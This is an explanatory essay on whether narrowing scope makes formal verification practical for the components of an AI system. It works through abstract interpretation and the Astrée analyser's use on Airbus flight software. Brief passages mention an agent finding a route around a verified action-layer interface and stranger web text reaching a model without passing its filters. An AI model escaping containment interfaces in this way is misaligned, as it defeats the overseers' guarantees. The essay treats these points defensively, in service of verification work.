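# Can narrowing the scope of formal verification make it practical for components of AI systems?

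## What formal verification proves, and the three ways to narrow it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property in every case the proof covers. Testing runs the system on some cases and inspects the results. The difference matters because a small change in input can cause a large change in how software behaves. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles day 365 correctly may freeze on day 366. Rushby, in *Introduction to Static Analysis for Assurance*, concludes that engineers have no sound basis for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones.

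Nobody knows how to verify a frontier language model as a whole. Part of the difficulty is that the model is an enormous set of numerical weights produced by training, not written by programmers. A more basic problem is that a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and no one has such a statement for "answers truthfully" or "refuses to help with crimes".

However, a model depends on other software to receive the user's request, schedule the computation on chips and carry out the actions specified in its output. Most of this is ordinary code, and some of it has an unusually precisely defined task. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, points out that the software that serves a language model has a "clean specification", because the next token (the next fragment of text) is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens. An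 engineer can hope to prove that the serving software computes this function correctly without knowing whether the model's answers are good. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) rests on a similar hope that formal verification, although it cannot remove every risk, could secure a large share of the vulnerable components around a model.

How far must the target shrink before a proof becomes practical, and is the proof still worth having afterwards?

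### The vocabulary, on a ten-line program

The clock in Microsoft's Zune music player stored the date as a number of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1. It converted that number into a year and a day within the year using code much like the following, which Rushby uses as a teaching example.

```
year = 1980
while days > 365:
    if leap(year):
        if days > 366:
            days = days - 366
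            year = year + 1
    else:
        days = days - 365
        year = year + 1
return year, days
```

On the last day of a leap year, the loop never ends. Once `days` has come down to 366, it is large enough to keep the loop going but too small to pass the inner test, so its value stops changing. This is why the players froze on 31 December 2008.

A *specification* is a precise statement of the property to prove. Here it might be that, for every day number from 1 upwards, the program stops and returns the right year and day. A specification can be short even when the program is long. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a data-compression program whose central requirement fits on one line: compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original.

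The words "from 1 upwards" are an *environment assumption*, a condition on inputs, hardware or surrounding software that the proof relies on but does not establish. If the clock supplies a negative number, the proof no longer applies. Proofs about AI systems need larger assumptions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of a framework through which a model acts on the world, assuming that every outside effect passes through the framework's interface. If an agent found another route, the theorem would still be true but would not protect the system.

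A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property true when it is false. A sound verifier cannot report that the Zune loop always stops, because it sometimes doesn't. It may, however, raise a *false alarm*, a warning about an error that cannot occur. Suppose an analyser records only whether `days` is negative, zero or positive. Subtracting one positive number from another can give any of the three, so the analyser warns that `days` may become negative. Rushby shows this happening on a variant of the loop. The warning is wrong because the program subtracts 366 only when `days` is large enough.

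This kind of analysis is called *abstract interpretation*. It computes with simplified descriptions that cover all of a program's possible behaviours. The set of available descriptions is called the *abstract domain*, and the choice of domain determines which false alarms appear. If the analysis uses intervals instead of signs, the inner test guarantees that `days` is at least 367, so the subtraction leaves at least 1 and the alarm disappears.

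A *machine-checked proof* is a proof in which a small program has verified every step. The lean-zip proof, checked in the proof language Lean, is an example. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee that the program behaves as intended. For the Zune program, it would include the compiler, the chip's arithmetic, the proof checker and the specification itself.

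The specification deserves the most suspicion because, as Donaldson warns, a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in it. For example, a hasty repair might change the inner test from 366 to 365. The loop would then always stop, and someone could correctly prove that `days` always ends between 0 and 365. But on New Year's Eve of a leap year, the player would show day 0 of the following year.

Proof checkers can fail too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug. The post says Lean code is still an important signal, but recommends running some tests before relying on code that an AI wrote.

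### Why no tool can decide everything

Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no automatic tool can take any program and any property and always determine correctly whether the program has that property. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then build a second program, G, which takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. G loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When given its own text, G would stop exactly when it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

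In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For example, no analyser can always determine whether a program will crash by dividing by zero. For any program P that never divides by zero and any input D, we can write a new program that runs P on D and then divides by zero. The new program crashes if and only if P stops on D, so such an analyser would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

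Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, restate the theorem for verification tools. Their verifier V takes a program P and an assertion a, always terminates, and answers either "true" or "don't know". It is sound if

V(P, a) = true ⟹ P satisfies a

and precise if the reverse implication holds as well, so that V proves every assertion that is true. For assertions about a program's input-output behaviour, they prove that a verifier can be both sound and precise only when every assertion is trivial, meaning that it holds of all programs or of none.

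The theorem does not imply that any particular program is impossible to verify, and some, such as a properly repaired Zune loop, are easy. The theorem also does not cover every question about programs. *Rice's theorem*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of whether a machine halts within five steps, which can be settled by running it for five steps. Real computers also have finite memory, which makes their behaviour decidable in principle. But as Donaldson explains, the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components in a system, so exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible.

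So a tool must lack at least one desirable feature. Rushby lists five: soundness, freedom from false alarms, automation, support for unbounded memory structures in the programs analysed, and a final result. The advice is to "Choose at most 4 of the 5".

Giving up automation means a person has to guide the proof, which can take a lot of work. Donaldson reports that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Vendors of commercial bug-finding tools mostly give up soundness instead because, as Rushby observes, their customers will not tolerate many false alarms. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of bugs, but an unsound tool can miss some, so it cannot show that there are none.

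A tool that stays sound and automatic loses precision, and on large programs even a small loss can create a lot of work. *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2007) gives the example of a program with 500,000 places where an alarm could arise. If the analyser raises an alarm at only 1% of them, engineers have 5,000 alarms to inspect by hand.

The remaining option is to give up generality. An engineer with one flight controller to certify loses almost nothing by this, though a researcher who wants a theory of all programs loses a great deal. Cousot proposes restricting the family of programs and then fitting the abstraction to the operations and algorithms that the family uses. The analyser remains sound and automatic, and recovers much of the lost precision.

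### Three ways to narrow

A verification claim consists of a program, a property, and the conditions under which the property should hold. An engineer can narrow any of the three, but the consequences differ considerably, as the Zune program shows.

One option is to accept fewer programs. Whether an arbitrary loop stops is undecidable, but a tool could accept only countdown loops, which change a counter by fixed amounts and end once it falls to some limit. To prove that such a loop stops, it is enough to check that every path through its body lowers the counter. A tool built for this *code family* (a class of programs with shared structure) would find that the counter doesn't fall when the year is a leap year and `days` equals 366. It would then reject the program, catching a real bug without human help. The same tool couldn't check a loop that waits for a network message. *Abstract interpretation*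 (Cousot, 2021) gives a stricter case in which termination is decidable, namely loops over linear arithmetic with no tests or other loops inside.

Another way is to keep the program general and weaken the property. For example, we could try to prove only that `days` never falls below 1, rather than that the program computes the right date. Interval analysis proves this for the original, faulty program, given any positive starting value. But the proof doesn't rule out the freeze on New Year's Eve, because the loop the player gets stuck in leaves `days` unchanged. Weak properties can still be practical, because some don't have to be written out for each program. Cousot calls the absence of run-time errors, such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array, an implicit specification, because the rules of the programming language supply most of it.

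The remaining option is to keep the faulty program and the full property but restrict the conditions. Suppose the date lies between 1 January 2005 and 30 December 2008, so that `days` starts at a value from 9,133 to 10,592. For each of those 1,460 values, the program stops and returns the right date. There are few enough values to test them all, and doing so would prove the property under this assumption. The proof would not cover 31 December 2008, the day the players froze.

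An assumption is more reliable when something enforces it. For example, the program could reject any day number outside the range. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for AI data centers that divides the system into partitions and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. This hardware helps enforce assumptions about which machines can send data to which others.

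Working tools usually narrow verification in more than one way. The Astrée analyser, described in École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, proved Airbus flight-control software free of run-time errors by restricting both the programs and the property it checks. GPUVerify, built by Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, is closer to AI hardware. It checks GPU kernels, which are functions that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor, for a single kind of error, the data race. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it.

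The narrow target made a shortcut possible. Because a race involves exactly two threads, GPUVerify examines an arbitrary pair and conservatively approximates what the others might do. It handled the majority of kernels in real benchmark suites. However, it raised false alarms on kernels whose safety depended on values that other threads had written, and its automated reasoning could be unpredictably slow. Donaldson credits the tool's success to a domain-specific abstraction, not to a general advance in verification. This is encouraging for anyone with a well-defined component to verify, but the same method may not carry over to even a similar component.

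### The components of a frontier AI system

The kinds of narrowing available depend largely on whether a component is ordinary code or learned weights. Ordinary code has an author, a structure and usually an intended function that somebody could write down. Learned weights have a precise mathematical definition, but there is usually no precise statement of what they should achieve. The table follows a request through a typical system, though the details vary by product.

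| Component | What it does | Code or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Identifies the user, applies usage limits, routes the request | Ordinary code |
| Input filter | Looks for forbidden requests | Usually learned weights |
| Tokeniser | Cuts text into numbered fragments | Ordinary code, with a table built from data |
| Inference engine | Groups requests, manages memory and runs the model's arithmetic on chips | Ordinary code |
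| Model | Computes the likely next token | Learned weights |
| Output filter | Looks for forbidden answers | Usually learned weights |
| Action layer | Receives the model's requested actions and decides whether to carry them out | Ordinary code |
| Sandbox and operating system | Confine the programs that carry out the actions | Ordinary code |

Everything in the table depends on hardware, which is separate from both code and weights. Circuits have exact designs, so engineers can state and prove properties of them much as they do for code.

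The safety filters added to a model are often models themselves, rather than simple programs that are easy to check. *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered guardrails, cites Llama Guard, a language model that filters inputs and outputs. Researchers lack a specification to prove such a filter against, just as they do for the main model, although some classifiers are small enough for them to prove limits on the outputs.

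The action layer is the more promising place to look for guarantees about conduct. Moon and Varshney stress that the frameworks through which agents act are conventional software, so engineers can specify and verify them regardless of the model's training or strategy. Their guarantees cover actions such as unauthorised network traffic and destructive file changes, but not truthfulness. The argument also depends on conventional code deciding whether to allow an action. Some action layers instead use a second model to check whether an action looks safe, so the decision again depends on learned weights.

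A request can also go through the stages in the table more than once. When an agent opens a web page or runs a program, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the model may ask for another action. Text from a stranger's web page can reach the model this way without passing through the filter that screened the user's original request.

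## How Astrée restricted its programs, properties and abstractions

Astrée checks one family of C programs for one class of errors, and its designers chose most of its mathematics to suit those programs and errors. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in 2003), Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues describe starting with a sound analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on their main program. They reduced the number to 11 by studying the code behind the alarms and changing the analyser. To understand those changes, we first need to see how such an analyser reaches conclusions about executions it never runs.

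### From states to intervals

Consider a small loop that Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, use as an example.

```
x = 1
while x < 100:
    x = x + 2
```

A *state* of a program is its current position together with the value of every variable. At the start of the loop body, the states that some execution can reach have x equal to 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99. If we could list every reachable state of a program, we could check whether any of them was about to divide by zero. But a flight-control program has thousands of variables and constantly receives new inputs, so no computer can list them all.

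The analyser therefore works with a simpler description. In the interval domain, it describes x by a pair of bounds, here [1, 99]. This range covers the 50 values x really takes, plus 49 even numbers it never takes. The extra values can cause a false alarm, but they can't hide an error as long as the description includes every value x can take.

Each statement then needs a *transfer function*, a rule that turns a description of the states before the statement into a description of the states after it. For `x = x + 2`, the rule adds 2 to both bounds. For the test `x < 100`, the rule cuts off everything above 99. Where the program branches, the analyser follows both branches and takes an interval that contains both results. Tools that bound the outputs of neural networks pass intervals through each layer in much the same way.

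Let F be the true effect of a statement on a set of states, F♯ its transfer function, and γ(A) the set of states that a description A covers. The transfer function is sound when

F(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(F♯(A))

for every A. In other words, if we run the statement from every state that the old description covers, we land only in states that the new description covers. The designer has to prove this once for each kind of statement. It then holds for every program built from those statements.

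Loops are harder, because there may be no limit on the number of passes. The analyser looks for a *stable* description, one that contains the starting state and that a further pass through the loop can't enlarge. For example, [1, 99] is a stable description of x at the start of the loop body. It contains the starting value, 1. Adding 2 gives [3, 101], and the loop test cuts this to [3, 99], which lies inside [1, 99]. By induction, x is in the interval at the start of every pass of every execution. A stable description is called a *loop invariant*, and it allows a finite calculation to cover infinitely many executions.

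The analyser still has to find the invariant. It could start from [1, 1] and follow the loop to [1, 3], [1, 5] and so on, but this takes about fifty rounds here and would never finish for a loop without a limit. *Widening* forces the process to end. When a bound keeps moving, the analyser sets it to infinity, so after [1, 1] and [1, 3] it tries [1, ∞). This interval is stable but too loose to rule out an overflow. *Narrowing* then recovers some precision by applying the effect of the loop again, and the loop's test cuts the upper bound back to 99.

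Astrée widens more cautiously, by moving an unstable bound to the next number on a list of thresholds, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The bound becomes infinite only when the list runs out. Suppose a control program updates a variable on every pass by x = 0.9x + t, where t lies between −1 and 1. A bound M on the size of x is stable if 0.9M + 1 ≤ M, which holds when M is at least 10. The analyser doesn't need to find 10 exactly, because any larger threshold is also stable. Even a bound of 1,000 rules out overflow in a number format that goes up to about 10³⁸.

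After finding an invariant for every loop, the analyser goes through the program one last time and raises an alarm at every operation that could fail under its description of the program's possible states.

### The programs and the property

The programs in Astrée's original family all have the same outline.

```
set the initial state
loop forever:
    read the inputs
    compute the new state and the outputs
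    write the outputs
    wait for the next clock tick
```

Control engineers specify the controller in a familiar form, such as a block diagram, and a proprietary tool translates it into C. The largest program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables.

The language features missing from this code matter as much as its outline, because each absence removes a specific difficulty. The programs never allocate memory while they run, never use recursion, and use pointers only to pass variables to functions. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* also excludes backward jumps and the use of C libraries. Without memory allocation, the analyser has a complete list of the variables before it begins, so it can keep a separate interval for each. Without recursion, it can analyse a function afresh at every call, as though the programmer had copied the function's body there.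 This generally takes a lot of computation, but it stops the circumstances of one call from making the results for another less precise.

Other features of the family make it harder to verify. Many verification tools cope with large programs by ignoring most of the variables, but in this code the values run through feedback loops that link distant components, and Blanchet and colleagues found that leaving out any part produced false alarms. Generated code also contains patterns that a human programmer would avoid. A person would write one combined test, but the generated code might store the result of the first test in a variable, perform unrelated operations, carry out the second test and then retrieve the first result. The team could not ask for changes to the code and had no access to the specification from which it was generated.

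The property Astrée checks is the absence of run-time errors, which include division by zero, array errors, arithmetic overflow and following an invalid pointer. A project's programming guidelines can add to the errors defined by the rules of C. Cousot and colleagues give the example of 16-bit integers. If a result falls outside the range −32,768 to 32,767, a given processor may handle it in a well-defined way, by wrapping it around to the other end. Astrée can still treat it as an error, because the programmer probably didn't intend it.

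Users must also give the ranges of a few inputs and the longest time the system will run. The time limit helps Astrée avoid false warnings about overflow. A counter that can go up by one on every pass has no finite stable interval, so interval analysis warns that it may overflow. But a system that makes 100 passes a second for at most ten hours makes at most 3.6 million passes, and the counter can't go higher than that. The 2003 version of Astrée proved such facts by tracking the difference between each variable and a hidden clock.

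The guarantee depends on these assumptions and several others. Bertrane and colleagues point out that the analysis is sound only for the integer sizes, memory layout and other machine details the user has selected. It also doesn't show that each pass finishes before the next tick, so engineers need a separate timing analysis.

### A domain for each coding pattern

To find out which abstractions the family needed, Blanchet and colleagues began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced alarms backwards through the code to the place where the analyser had lost information. Sometimes the existing domains could express the missing fact, but a transfer function or a widening step was too crude to find it. At other times no existing domain could express the fact, and they had to invent a new one. Because generated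 code repeats the same patterns, one repair typically removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds.

Interval analysis can't bound the output of a rate limiter. Miné (2004), in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, describes one whose output follows an input between −128 and 128 but may change by at most D on each pass, where D is between 0 and 16. The output stays within the input's range because it only moves towards the input and never past it. Interval analysis can't record that the program adds D to the old output only when the input is at least D higher, so it allows the output to grow by 16 on every pass without limit.

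The *octagon* domain stores limits on sums and differences of two variables, of the form ±X ± Y ≤ c, which outline a shape with at most eight sides. With these relations, any output bound of 144 or more is stable. Astrée's thresholds give a bound of 261, which is about twice the true limit of 128 but still low enough to exclude an overflow.

The computing time for an octagon grows with the cube of the number of variables, so Astrée builds many small octagons, each for a group of variables that appear together in a block of code. On the largest program it built 2,600 octagons, with four variables each on average. Only 400 improved the result, so the next run could leave out the rest. Restricting the abstraction this way works because the relations that matter in this code are mostly local.

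The habit of storing test results calls for something different. Bertrane and colleagues give this example.

```
b = (x >= 6)
...
if b:
    y = 10 / (x - 4)
```

The division is safe, because b is true only when x is at least 6. An analyser that keeps separate intervals for b and x doesn't record this connection, so it warns that x may be 4. Astrée's *decision trees* record it by keeping one interval for x when b is true and another for when b is false. Each additional true-or-false variable can double the size of the tree. When the team didn't limit how many of these variables could be grouped together, some groups contained 36 and the analysis became far too slow. A limit of three per group was enough to analyse this family of programs precisely.

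Merging branches too soon can also cause false alarms. If one branch sets x to −1 and the other sets it to 1, the merged interval is [−1, 1], which contains 0, so a later division by x raises a false alarm. *Trace partitioning* delays the merge and analyses the code that follows separately for each branch. Astrée needs this for interpolation tables in control software, where the program finds the table cell that contains the input and applies that cell's formula. If the analyser merged the cells first, it would combine inputs from one cell with the formulas for all the others. Because each delayed merge means analysing the same code again, the 2003 version partitioned traces only in a few functions that the user selected, and merged the cases when the function returned.

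Rounding affects all of these domains. Floating-point numbers, the usual computer approximation to real numbers, have a fixed number of digits, so almost every operation introduces a small error. The usual rules of algebra therefore fail, and (x + y) + z may differ from x + (y + z). The analyser can easily correct intervals by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Octagons and ellipses depend on algebra, so Miné replaces each floating-point operation with the exact operation on real numbers plus an interval wide enough for the worst rounding error. The analyser can then apply ordinary algebra. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, X − 0.25X becomes X times a coefficient in a very narrow interval around 0.75, plus an error term of about 10⁻³⁸.

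The rewriting also improves precision. Suppose X is between 0 and 1 and the program computes X − 0.2X. Bounding the two terms separately gives [−0.2, 1], while simplifying the expression to 0.8X first gives [0, 0.8].

Some variables drift because of rounding alone. Generated code may divide a variable by a constant at the start of a pass and multiply it by the same constant at the end. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, but with rounding the variable may grow slightly on each pass, so no finite interval is stable. Astrée has a domain for this too. It bounds the growth after n passes by a factor of about (1 + ε)ⁿ, where ε is the size of a single relative error. For 32-bit numbers ε is about 10⁻⁷, and Bertrane and colleagues calculate that ten hours at 100 passes a second gives a factor of about 1.43. The domain can prove the variable is safe only because the user has limited the running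 time.

### The digital filter, worked in full

Control programs use digital filters to smooth the readings from their sensors. In a second-order filter, each output depends on the latest input and on the two previous outputs. Take the filter

X′ = 1.5X − 0.7Y + t

where X is the latest output, Y is the one before it, X′ is the new output and t is an input with |t| ≤ 1. After each pass, X moves into Y and X′ moves into X. Both start at 0. Can the output overflow?

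We can find the true worst case by feeding in a single input of 1, following the response as it dies away, and adding up the absolute values. The total is about 9.3, so no sequence of inputs can push the output beyond that. The hard part is finding a description that the analyser can prove stable.

Suppose first that X and Y both lie in the interval [−B, B]. The largest value that the formula allows for X′ comes from X = B, Y = −B and t = 1:

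|X′| ≤ 1.5B + 0.7B + 1 = 2.2B + 1

This is greater than B for every B ≥ 0, so no interval of this kind is stable. Starting from 1, the bound grows to 3.2, 8.04, 18.7 and so on. Intervals that aren't centred on zero aren't stable either. If X has an interval of width w, the interval for Y must be at least as wide, because Y takes the old values of X. The new interval for X then has a width of at least 1.5w + 0.7w + 2, which is greater than w. Widening therefore passes every threshold and reaches infinity, and the analyser reports a possible overflow that can't happen.

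Octagons also fail on this filter. Cousot and colleagues explain that, on a plot of X against Y, each pass rotates the set of possible points and shrinks it slightly, and that when a shape with corners rotates, some corner sticks out of the original outline.

An ellipse has no corners. Define

Q(X, Y) = X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y²

so that the points with Q(X, Y) ≤ k form an ellipse whose size depends on k. Blanchet and colleagues arrived at this shape by looking at typical filters in the code and searching for an invariant by hand.

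To see why it works, leave out the input for a moment and write U = 1.5X − 0.7Y for the new output. The new pair is (U, X), and

Q(U, X) = U² − 1.5UX + 0.7X² = U(U − 1.5X) + 0.7X²

From the definition of U, we have U − 1.5X = −0.7Y. Substituting this gives

Q(U, X) = −0.7Y(1.5X − 0.7Y) + 0.7X² = 0.7(X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y²) = 0.7 Q(X, Y)

So a pass without input reduces Q by exactly 30%, whatever the values of X and Y.

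Now put the input back. Because 1.5² is less than 4 × 0.7, Q is positive unless X and Y are both 0. This means that √Q behaves like a length and obeys the triangle inequality: the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The true new pair is (U + t, X), which is the sum of (U, X) and (t, 0). The first has length √0.7 · √Q(X, Y), as we have just shown, and the second has length |t|, which is at most 1. Therefore

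√Q(X′, X) ≤ √0.7 · √Q(X, Y) + 1

If Q(X, Y) ≤ k before the pass, the right-hand side is at most √0.7 · √k + 1. The ellipse is stable if this is no greater than √k, which means

√k ≥ 1 / (1 − √0.7) ≈ 6.12, or k ≥ (1 / (1 − √0.7))² ≈ 37.5

The starting point, with X = Y = 0, lies inside the ellipse, so every later point does too.

It remains to turn the ellipse into a limit on X. Completing the square gives

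Q(X, Y) = 0.7(Y − (15/14)X)² + (11/56)X²

The first term can't be negative, so (11/56)X² ≤ k. With k ≈ 37.5, this gives X² ≤ 191 and |X| ≤ 13.8.

Blanchet and colleagues state the argument for any filter X′ = aX − bY + t with 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and |t| ≤ T. The ellipse X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k is stable whenever k ≥ (T / (1 − √b))². The analyser reads a and b from the program and takes T from the interval domain, so it only has to find k. Any larger k also gives a stable ellipse, so the analyser can use thresholds as it did for intervals. If the thresholds were powers of ten, it would choose k = 100 for the example above and conclude that |X| ≤ 22.6.

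The proof must account for floating-point rounding errors to be sound, so the published domain adds a small term to the shrinking factor √b. For this filter in 32-bit arithmetic, the term raises the factor from 0.836660 to 0.836661 and the limit on X by about 0.0001.

Real programs also sometimes reset their filters, and the ellipse must contain the values after a reset. If the program sets X and Y to the same number between −10 and 10, Q is at most 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the new values are already inside the ellipse. An analyser that had only separate intervals for X and Y would have to allow for X = 10 and Y = −10, where Q is 320. An ellipse of that size is stable but gives only the looser bound |X| ≤ 40.4. Astrée's domains therefore exchange facts as they run. The filter domain uses the equality between X and Y and the range of t, and its result then tightens the interval for X.

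The limit of 13.8 is about 50% higher than the true maximum of 9.3. In *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, Feret narrows this kind of gap by calculating the effect of the most recent inputs exactly and using the ellipse only for the remaining effect of older inputs. The exact calculation helps more with filters that combine several successive inputs, because the effects of those inputs partly cancel, and a cruder method would add them together as if they did not.

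Cousot and colleagues conclude that user assertions help only when the analyser's domains can express an invariant strong enough to prove them. Suppose, for example, that an engineer correctly asserts that |X| ≤ 13.8. The interval domain can't use this, because a single pass from that interval gives a bound of 2.2 × 13.8 + 1 ≈ 31.4. The assertion is true but not stable, so the analyser can't confirm it.

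### Finite and infinite classes of programs

Blanchet and colleagues justify the whole approach with the theoretical claim that, for any finite class of programs, an appropriate abstract domain can achieve full precision and great efficiency. This sounds surprisingly strong, since no analyser can be both sound and precise for all programs.

The claim rests on *Partial Completeness of Abstract Fixpoint Checking* (Cousot, 2000). A correct program has an invariant that contains the starting states, is preserved by every step and excludes all errors. We can build a domain with two descriptions, this invariant and "anything at all". For the filter, they would be "Q ≤ 37.5" and "X and Y may have any value". The analyser starts with the ellipse, checks that one pass stays inside it, and finishes without a false alarm. For a finite class of programs, a single finite domain can hold one such invariant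 for each correct program.

However, whoever builds the domain must already know the invariants. Cousot concludes that finding the right abstraction always amounts to a full correctness proof. The finite-class result therefore shows that a precise analyser exists but does not help us build one. The two-description domain is also useless for anything else. If we change the coefficient 1.5 to 1.4, the ellipse we calculated is no longer stable, although the new filter is just as safe.

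A practical analyser has to work on programs its designers have never seen, so the class it serves is in effect infinite. Bertrane and colleagues illustrate the difference between infinite and finite domains with a loop that counts from 0 up to some constant n. The interval domain finds the exact range [0, n] for every n. A finite domain contains only finitely many intervals, so it can be exact for only finitely many of these loops. The designer therefore needs a pattern with blanks that the analyser can fill in, such as [lower, upper] or X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k, together with transfer functions and a widening for that pattern.

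Finding such a pattern is a mathematical discovery, and in 2003 no automatic method could replace it. Some verification tools refine their own abstractions by examining each false alarm and adding a fact that would have prevented it. On the filter, the false alarms would appear as corners sticking out of a series of boxes. The tool would have to infer the ellipse from these corners and then devise the algorithms for computing with it. It could try to approximate the ellipse with many straight edges, but Bertrane and colleagues judge that choosing the edges is almost as hard as finding the ellipse.

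Researchers can later widen the pattern that a domain covers. In *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems*, Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues observe that Feret's domain covers only a specific class of controllers, and propose ellipsoids for a wider class of linear systems. The effort of designing a domain is also easier to justify when many programs use it. Blanchet and colleagues propose that specialists design the domains once, and that engineers then adapt the analyser to each new program by adjusting a few parameters, such as the thresholds. They contrast this with proof assistants, where changing the program usually requires considerable work on the proof.

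The scheme's weak point is that nobody can say exactly which programs a set of domains will handle well. Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato prove in *Analyzing Program Analyses* that for any non-trivial abstraction, no algorithm can list all and only the programs on which the analysis is exact. Their examples show that a small change to a program can make the analysis inexact. If x starts at 9 and a loop subtracts 1 while x is positive, interval analysis finds the exact final value, 0. If the loop subtracts 2, the final value is −1, but interval analysis can only narrow it to [−1, 0]. A division by x on the next line would then raise a false alarm.

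Astrée's designers could therefore describe their family of programs by how engineers produce the code and which C features it leaves out, but neither description guarantees a precise result. A new program from the same code generator may contain a pattern that none of Astrée's abstract domains can express. The analysis will still be sound, and the engineers will learn about the pattern from the alarms.

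## What industrial use demanded, and what happened outside the code family

In 2001 Airbus was planning a new aircraft that would rely on far more software than earlier ones, and testing on that scale would have been very expensive. According to Mauborgne's lecture slides *ASTRÉE*, the company had no formal specifications to prove its programs against, and it couldn't hire highly trained proof specialists or spend much time on false alarms. Airbus wanted evidence that its critical software had no bugs. Bug-finding tools were little help, because critical software written under strict rules has few bugs left to find.

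### Why a few per cent of false alarms is too many

An analyser that leaves 5% to 15% of the possible errors unsettled is good enough for a compiler. If the compiler can't prove that an array access is safe, it leaves a check in the program, which then runs slightly slower. In verification, somebody has to settle each remaining operation by hand to complete the proof. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that dealing with false alarms at a 5% rate would take several person-years for a program with a few hundred thousand lines.

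Cousot reaches a similar result with the example of a program with 500,000 possible alarms. A 5% rate would leave 25,000 alarms to inspect, which at half an hour each would take 12,500 hours, or about seven years of one engineer's time. Airbus also maintains its aircraft for more than 20 years and regularly patches their software, so much of this work would have to be repeated.

Engineers can't save time by checking only a sample of the alarms, because one alarm can hide another. *Astrée*, a report by the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris, gives an example of this.

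```
int t[4];
int x = 1;
t[i] = 0;
y = 1 / x;
```

Suppose i can be anything from 0 to 10. The array has only four elements, so Astrée warns about the third line. It doesn't warn about the division, although writing past the end of the array could overwrite x with 0. Nobody can predict what a program will do after corrupting its own memory, so Astrée then analyzes only the executions without that error, where i is between 0 and 3. An engineer who wrongly dismisses the array warning will get no warning about the division.

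### Results inside the family

Astrée's developers proved a 10,000-line sample of avionics code free of run-time errors in June 2002. In autumn 2003 they did the same for the Airbus A340's control software, which had about 100,000 lines. Mauborgne reports that the A380's software had 700,000 lines and 30,000 global variables, and that Astrée analysed it in six hours without a false alarm.

Analyzing the 132,000-line program on which Blanchet and colleagues cut the false alarms from 1,200 to 11 took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC. Leaving out the octagons that hadn't helped in an earlier run reduced the time to 40 minutes. Some versions of the program produced only three alarms.

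The invariant that Astrée found for this program's main loop took up 4.5 megabytes as text. It included about 38,000 octagon constraints, 25,400 facts about the clock and 1,900 ellipses. It also contained more than 16,000 floating-point constants, of which at most 550 appeared in the program. With a proof assistant, the user would have had to help find these facts, which is hardly practical at this scale.

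Bertrane and colleagues give later results for two families of avionics software. The smaller programs are fragments of real ones, and the larger ones are successive versions of complete programs.

| Lines of code | Analysis time | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 370 | 5 seconds | 0 |
| 70,000 | 2 h 10 min | 2 |
| 166,000 | 6 h 14 min | 10 |
| 82,000 | 41 min | 2 |
| 290,000 | 7 h 2 min | 3 |
| 492,000 | 13 h 21 min | 2 |
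| 647,000 | 22 h 40 min | 13 |
| 808,800 | 50 h 13 min | 1 |

The number of alarms hardly depends on the size of the program, as an engineer would hope if the domains fit the family's coding patterns. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2009) explain in *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?* that the running time depends on both the program's size and the number of rounds the analyser needs to find a stable description of the main loop. Programs with more complicated feedback need more rounds.

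Building the tool took four or five researchers about seven years, or roughly 30 person-years, not counting the decades of theory behind it. The first family of programs took three of those years. The second took only about one more year, because the developers could reuse many of the domains.

### How Airbus removed the remaining alarms

The developers designed the domains, and Airbus engineers tuned the analyser for each program. Delmas and Souyris describe this work on a control program with about 200,000 lines of C and more than 10,000 global variables. Each complete analysis took around six hours.

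The engineers first had to supply whatever the C code left out. They rewrote some assembly-language functions in C, removed others, and replaced the sine function with a stub that could return any number from −1 to 1. They specified the input ranges and limited the main loop to 3.6 million passes. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010) note in *Astrée* that the tool lists all such assumptions in its report, so engineers can check them again when operating conditions change.

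The first run produced 467 alarms. To investigate one, the engineers worked backwards through the block diagram the code came from, labelling each connection with the range that Astrée had computed. A sudden jump in the ranges usually showed where the analyser had lost precision. They then copied the code responsible into a small test program, where they could try changes without waiting six hours for each result.

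Many alarms came from a short piece of code called SYNC, which the program used in several places. In one place, Astrée's range for the output was about 200 times as wide as its range for the input. When one SYNC fed into another, the range soon reached the limits of the number format. Astrée had no domain for this pattern, and none of its existing settings helped. Its developers found that it was widening too often and added an option to widen half as often, which left 327 alarms.

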